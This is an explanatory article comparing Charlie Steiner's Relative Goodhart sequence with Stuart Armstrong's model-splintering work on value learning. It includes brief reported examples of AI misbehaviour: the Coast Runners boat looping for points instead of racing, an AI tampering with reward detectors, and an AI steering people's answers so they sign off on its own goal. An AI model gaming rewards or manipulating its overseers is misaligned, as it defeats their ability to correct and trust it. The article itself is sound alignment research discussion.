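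Steiner thought the change was "a huge opportunity". Nobody can compare a model with unknown True Values, but "when comparing models to other models, nothing there is unknowable". This advantage depends on which models the designers include, because if every model contains the same mistake, they will agree and the comparison won't reveal it. Steiner acknowledged that comparing preferences across models that divide up the world differently was an open problem.

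### Staying where the models agree

Steiner called the range of situations in which reasonable models roughly agree about a person's preferences the domain of validity. Newtonian mechanics has a similar limit, since it becomes unreliable near the speed of light. For values, the models must agree about preferences and not only about behaviour. Two models might always predict the same behaviour but give opposite accounts of what the person wants in some unusual case, which would then lie outside the domain.

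He used a choice of meal to explain why an AI might leave the domain. Ten models of someone's tastes score a meal out of 10. Nine give it 2, and the last gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averages the models will prefer this meal to a second one that all ten score at 8. An AI that goes by the lowest score will compare 2 with 8 and choose the second meal. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average also works, since the first meal's score falls to about −198 while the second's stays at 8.

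The result depends partly on the scale. If the designers capped every score at 10, the odd meal would average only 2.8, so plain averaging would reject it. But a cap would not help with less obvious cases, and choosing a fair common scale is part of the open problem of comparing models.

Steiner argued that this pessimism makes no sense for someone who believes in one true model. If only one of the ten were true and each were equally likely, the odd meal would offer a one-in-ten chance of something worth 1,000, and averaging would be the right way to handle the uncertainty. Steiner saw no such chance because he considered all ten models acceptable descriptions of the same person. He also had a meta-preference against outcomes that one model rates extremely highly while others return "confused".

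His claim is a little too strong. A believer in True Values could also reject the odd meal because a score of 1,000 is probably a bad estimate, and could shrink it as in the calculation above. But the believer should stop discounting the score once there is enough evidence that the estimate is precise, whereas Steiner's caution can remain even when all the models predict the person perfectly, because they may still disagree about what the person wants.

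One commenter suggested building this by training several sub-models with slightly different data or starting points, and treating a situation as unsafe when their predicted values vary widely. The AI would still need to explore somewhat, balancing that against the risk. The suggestion is practical, but sub-models that share most of their training may agree only because of that shared training.

### Where true values still work

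Steiner kept Absolute Goodhart for easy cases. In one, OpenAI trained an AI to play the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle endlessly through three power-ups, crashing and on fire, without finishing the race. The programmers were wrong about what the AI would do. Every reasonable model of them includes a wish for the boat to race, so speaking of what they truly wanted does no harm. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner wrote that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law are of this kind, and that the relative and absolute versions look alike only on such easy problems.

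Even a faulty proxy can be harmless if the AI has little room to misuse it. In the game *Breakout*, bricks at the back are worth more points, so an AI that maximizes its score will favour them even if people would rather it finished the round quickly. It still plays well, because there is no disastrous way to score in the game. Steiner did not expect the same to be true of an AI acting in the whole world.

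The difference shows in how he judged proposed remedies. Quantilization, which Garrabrant had suggested for the extremal type, keeps an AI among fairly ordinary plans. Steiner thought it avoided the worst options, but that a random choice from even the top 1 per cent was too weak for problems that people find hard. According to *Goodhart: Endgame*, methods that limit an AI's side effects keep the world close to familiar conditions but give people few ways to say how they want to be modelled. Designers cannot easily hand that job to a separate component, because people may have preferences about how the whole AI works. Steiner was more hopeful about an AI that imitates human reasoning, although someone would still have to decide what counts as better reasoning. He trusted this method less the further designers pushed it beyond human ability.

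### Does the law need true values to be true?

A commenter on the first version of the introduction questioned whether Steiner had shown that True Values do not exist. The commenter took them to be the settings of some model that describes a person as an agent. The commenter argued that no settings will describe anyone perfectly, but that this is true of most models and not very interesting. Steiner would have to show that no settings are close to good enough. The commenter thought the choices his post said an observer must make, such as which physical system to study and how to resolve inconsistencies, showed only that good settings are hard to find.

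The commenter also argued that Goodhart's law does not need True Values to exist, because it works as an impossibility result. Someone proving that a task is impossible can assume the most favorable conditions, which here means assuming that True Values exist. If proxies are dangerous even when there is a correct answer to approximate, removing that answer makes things worse, "or different at the very least".

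Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the naive picture in which people have a utility function and researchers judge an AI by comparing its results with it. He wanted to know how to talk formally about misalignment without such a unique standard. The commenter found the question interesting but still thought Steiner was calling the picture wrong while arguing only that it was hard to use. Steiner thanked the commenter, said he needed to make his claim clearer, and proposed a conversation while he revised the posts. The commenter accepted, hoping to discuss presenting Goodhart's law as an impossibility result in a textbook, and the thread ended with the disagreement unresolved.

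The rewritten introduction answers half of the objection. Steiner no longer relies on the list of difficulties, and states directly that people do not have True Values hidden inside them. He writes that inferring any values at all is "a theory-laden act of inference". This makes his position clear, though someone who thinks one model is far better than all the others could still reject it.

He did not reply directly to the point about impossibility, but the rest of the sequence suggests an answer. Assuming True Values helps the AI's designers by giving them a definite target, but it also makes that target extremely small and counts every miss as a failure. Removing the assumption therefore need not make the task harder. In *Goodhart: Endgame* Steiner described the new aim as landing "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". An impossibility result about hitting a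 single point does not rule out hitting a region. Steiner had not shown that anyone can hit this region, and he called an actual solution the biggest unsolved problem.

Later writers have continued to assume a fixed goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimization a developer's utility will plausibly start to fall, possibly without limit, as the proxy rises, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Mateusz traces every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about how an action affects the target. The mistake may be about what causes what, the form of the relationship, or the randomness involved. On this account, someone who knew all the relevant facts could in principle choose the best action for their preferences, "whatever it is" that they prefer. This suits a factory or a medical trial, where people can say what they are aiming at, but it does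 not help with Steiner's reluctant addict, because two observers can agree on all the causes and still disagree about what the addict wants.

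## Steiner and Armstrong compared, 2021 to 2026

Armstrong had reached the same problem differently, by asking what happens to a value when the concepts in it break down. He called this model splintering and wrote about it at length in 2020. In one of his examples, an ancient Greek engineer builds an AI and Homer tells it to increase people's honour. Armstrong guessed that people in a culture built on honour would have felt it was one definite thing. But the word has since come to cover reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and nobility of soul, and an AI can raise some of these while lowering others.

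Armstrong expected happiness to splinter in the same way. He asked whether someone with no sense of identity could be happy, and concluded that there is no correct answer to discover, so people will have to choose whether to apply the word to such a person. This is consistent with Steiner's view of his reluctant addict. But Armstrong starts with concepts that fail when someone moves to a new model of the world, while Steiner starts with two observers who can disagree about the addict before anything has changed.

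Armstrong also gave up the idea of a perfect answer that an AI should approximate. Some philosophers hope to discover the true morality and others to construct one, but neither group has anything a programmer could implement. He proposed working on the step from one imperfect model to the next, because "we don't know perfection, but we do know improvements and extensions". He thought a few such steps might be enough since, for example, nobody needs to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one.

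### Goodhart's law as splintering

Steiner cited Armstrong for the remark that Goodhart's law is "model splintering for values". Armstrong makes a closely related argument in *Reward splintering for AI design*. He imagines an AI that talks to people, who then click to say whether they were happy or disappointed. In training, the AI gets a reward of 1 for each happy click. People who click "happy" nearly always smile as well, so the training data fit two goals, getting happy clicks and getting smiles.

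This does no harm while clicks and smiles occur together. But some people smile and leave without answering, and bored people click at random. Once the AI has encountered enough of these cases, the two goals require different behaviour, and Armstrong says that the reward itself has splintered.

He proposed a way for the AI to measure this. The AI lists the goals that fit its training data and weights each by its fit and simplicity. It then compares the best it could do on each goal separately with the best it could do on the weighted mixture. As an invented example, suppose clicks and smiles have equal weight and the AI has three policies.

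| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Equal mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pursue clicks | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue smiles | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pursue both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best score on each goal is 10, so the average of the two best scores is 10. The best score on the mixture is 6, which leaves a gap of 4. If the third policy scored 9 on both goals, the gap would be only 1. When the gap passes some threshold, the AI should become more cautious or ask people what they meant.

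Clicks are the proxy in this example, but smiles are not the true goal. Like Steiner's Relative Goodhart, it compares several reasonable readings of the same evidence. The remark is a little too broad, because a reward can splinter when the AI only learns something new, whereas Goodhart's law requires somebody to be optimizing. Another of Armstrong's cases fits Goodhart's law better. An AI police officer learns to enforce the law while it cannot change the law. If it becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, "enforce the law" no longer has a clear meaning, and the AI's own choices have caused the ambiguity. Armstrong wanted extra caution in such cases.

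### Steiner's own comparison

A commenter under *Goodhart: Endgame* summarized the sequence and asked how Steiner's view compared with one of Armstrong's posts. Steiner called it "super similar to a lot of Stuart Armstrong's stuff". He listed three shared ideas, which he described as more Armstrong's than his own: human preferences are under-defined, a less obvious part of what people call Goodhart's law comes from this, and it is acceptable to "just pick something that seems good to us".

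Steiner wrote that the biggest contrast with Armstrong was that, as far as he remembered, he had not used the word "utility" in the whole sequence. He had used it in the post above his comment, which says that "there is no human utility function to put inside the AI". But he was rejecting the idea of such a function, and Armstrong planned to construct one, so the contrast is real.

Steiner also thought Armstrong was more interested in building imperfect models of people "with the tools at hand", while he himself wanted new technologies and insights that would let an AI learn the whole structure of those models. He suspected a third difference, over how to use abstract reasoning to get better at judging proposals for value learning, but found it hard to put into words.

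Steiner disputed only one of the commenter's five points, that people implicitly trust their own future preferences in very strange situations because they have no alternative. He would not trust his own judgement in a situation that someone had picked because it made his judgement strange. He would want a trustworthy AI to look at such situations "and then not go there". In the post, he had denied that there is an "indescribable heavenworld" hidden where the models of human preferences disagree. He thought the idea of a preference stops working there.

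The commenter agreed about situations chosen to mislead, but pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AIs to invent new technologies. This is a good objection to relying mainly on staying in the domain of validity. It also shows why Armstrong's work is useful, since he was asking how an AI should extend a value when it cannot stay in situations where the value is clear. The thread ends with this comment, its third, and has no reply from Steiner.

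At the end of the same comment, the commenter guessed that Armstrong wanted a utility function because he thought an agent that maximizes one is in reflective equilibrium in a way that other systems are not.

### Stability and the case against "the human's utility function"

The commenter's account is roughly right about the finished utility function. As Armstrong argued in 2019, contradictory preferences are unstable in anyone who can edit their own mind. A utility function has no contradictions to remove, and an agent that has one uses it to judge any proposed change to its goals. The agent has reason to refuse such changes because they would usually make it do worse by its current function.

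However, Armstrong did not want to get there by looking for a person's reflective equilibrium, because he feared that the search would drift too far from the person's starting values. When he discussed this in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said his agenda was not meant as a philosophical ideal.

Steiner argued against the phrase on 8 December 2022 in "Take 7: You should talk about 'the human's utility function' less", one of a series of short, opinionated posts. He called it "junk food for alignment research". He knew that researchers often use the phrase as a simplification. For example, a researcher may want to show that a training method would fail to learn the correct utility function even if people had one, and expect to adapt the argument to real people later.

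Steiner thought the adaptation would usually fail because an AI that learns from real people has a different task, "something that's more like learning a trustworthy process". A researcher who forgets this may design an AI for problems that arise only if there is a correct function to find. He advised discussing human values together with the method the AI uses to infer them, and asking how people could communicate with the AI and come to trust that method. If those details made no difference to an argument, he thought the utility function probably added nothing to it either.

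One commenter gave the best defence of the phrase they could, then rejected it. The defence was that an agent whose decisions are coherent has a utility function, so one could imagine an AI aligned with a particular person and call its function the person's own. The commenter objected that an aligned AI would have good stand-ins for its real preferences only in some situations, and that some possibilities would always be too complicated for it to judge. It could have a utility function over the situations it understands, but not over everything that could physically happen.

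The commenter's second reason bears on Armstrong's argument from stability. Human preferences depend partly on surroundings and keep changing with them, so an aligned AI would always have to take those surroundings into account, not just while it was learning. Armstrong could answer that a utility function can rank whole histories, including ones where people remain free to change their minds. But someone would have to build that freedom into the function correctly before the AI began to protect the function from change.

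Another commenter wrote that any set of behaviours maximizes some utility function, so the only question is whether that description is useful. The first commenter replied that some behaviour doesn't maximize any utility function, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A.

A third commenter thought the term "human utility function" was fine as long as nobody expected the function to be simple, since it might have billions of terms or be impossible to write as a sum. They compared people to physical systems, whose behaviour follows from a single mathematical rule however complicated they are. Someone who appears to be Steiner replied, "There is not a thing that is *the* human utility function", even among very messy ones. The commenter answered that there is a single fact about what a person would do in a room with a cat. The replier accepted that physics can predict people, but said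 that an AI should not conclude that what they "really want is to follow the laws of physics".

The reply is persuasive because predicting what someone does doesn't settle which of their actions express their values. Another participant cited people who eat meat or smoke but would rather not. The defender of complicated functions said values with no effect on what people strive for need not count. The other participant then asked why anyone would want to save humanity on those terms.

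Researchers can also be too quick to see a utility function in a machine. One commenter claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion has one, because its training teaches it how to adjust an image to make it more probable. Another replied that the program does not produce the most probable image, and that trying to produce it might give a very typical picture or a meaningless one. The first commenter withdrew the claim.

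"Take 7" is a stronger objection to trying to *find* a utility function than to Armstrong's approach, because he had said since 2019 that he would construct U_H. He can accept that many functions describe a person equally well and still choose one. The remaining dispute is whether an AI should end up with a single function, which affects what the AI would do.

Suppose two acceptable models of a person score outcome X at 10 and 0, and outcome Y at 0 and 10. A cautious AI that uses the lowest score rates each outcome at 0. Both models give a coin toss between X and Y an expected score of 5, so an AI that calculates each model's expected score before taking the lowest will prefer the toss to either outcome. An AI that maximizes the expected value of one utility function can't prefer the toss to both outcomes, because the toss never has a higher expected utility than the better outcome.

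If the AI takes the lowest score for each outcome first, the toss is worth 0 and the preference disappears. That AI does have a utility function, though a very cautious one. Armstrong can therefore include much of Steiner's pessimism in U_H, but not every form of it. Steiner recommended giving more weight to the pessimistic models but did not specify at which stage the AI should do so.

### Where the learning starts

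Steiner and Armstrong both worried that a value-learning AI's conclusions depend on where it begins. Steiner credited Armstrong with pointing out the problems this can cause, and wanted to understand the process well enough to make it lead "somewhere sensible". He did not think designers could remove the dependence, because an AI has to begin with some reason to study the values of humans and not, say, the "values" of evolution. The questions he left unsolved include how little an AI could start with and still learn that humans are its subject.

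Armstrong showed how the order of learning can matter even when nobody is trying to influence the result. Suppose that every red object in an AI's training is a cube and the AI gets a reward for counting them. At first it perceives only colour. When it moves into a wider world, it goes on counting red objects, and when it later learns to perceive shape, it has no reason to stop. But an AI that perceived colour and shape from the start would see that its training might have been about cubes. Armstrong proposed that the AI compare each new model directly with its original training, not just with the previous model, so that it would notice the ambiguity and could ask about it.

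*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a problem with asking people about their preferences. Different questions could lead them to endorse different goals, and an AI that can predict their answers is close to choosing its own goal and "getting humans to sign off on it". Armstrong suggested giving the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, and letting it ask people about further examples. He admitted that a sufficiently capable AI would be able to predict and steer those answers too. People could then teach it nothing more, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, perhaps with an extra layer of caution. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on what the AI had learned before that stage.

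### Concept extrapolation and later work

By 2022 Armstrong was at the company Aligned AI, working on how to carry a concept over from one model of the world to another. He called this concept extrapolation, or value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal. For example, an AI might get its reward from detectors that measure a gas in the atmosphere. If it tampers with the detectors, the reward no longer tracks the gas, and the AI needs a way to apply the reward's original purpose in a situation its designers had not considered. Armstrong believed that solving this problem would help with most approaches to AI safety.

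One early critic of model splintering wanted a sharper definition. If a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, it will fail on a white cat even though its model has not changed. The critic thought it important to distinguish this from cases where the program revises its concepts, because designers would prevent the two failures differently. Armstrong was more interested in what an AI could do for itself once it suspected trouble. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he placed visits to unfamiliar places and changes in basic concepts on one continuum. He said there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several.

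Armstrong had also tried to express the theory in terms of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. In slides for a talk, he noted that a change of environment fitted well but that transitions between models, the part he had set out to explain, were "not so easy to understand".

Steiner later commented that he still endorsed his sequence. A reader who had just finished it agreed, and compared value learning to a soft science in which researchers test their models and do not trust them beyond the range that experiments support. In December 2023 Steiner published a review of methods for estimating uncertainty in neural networks. Such estimates matter for any AI that must notice when a situation is unfamiliar. He published no posts in 2025, and his January 2026 post was about simulations of proportional representation.
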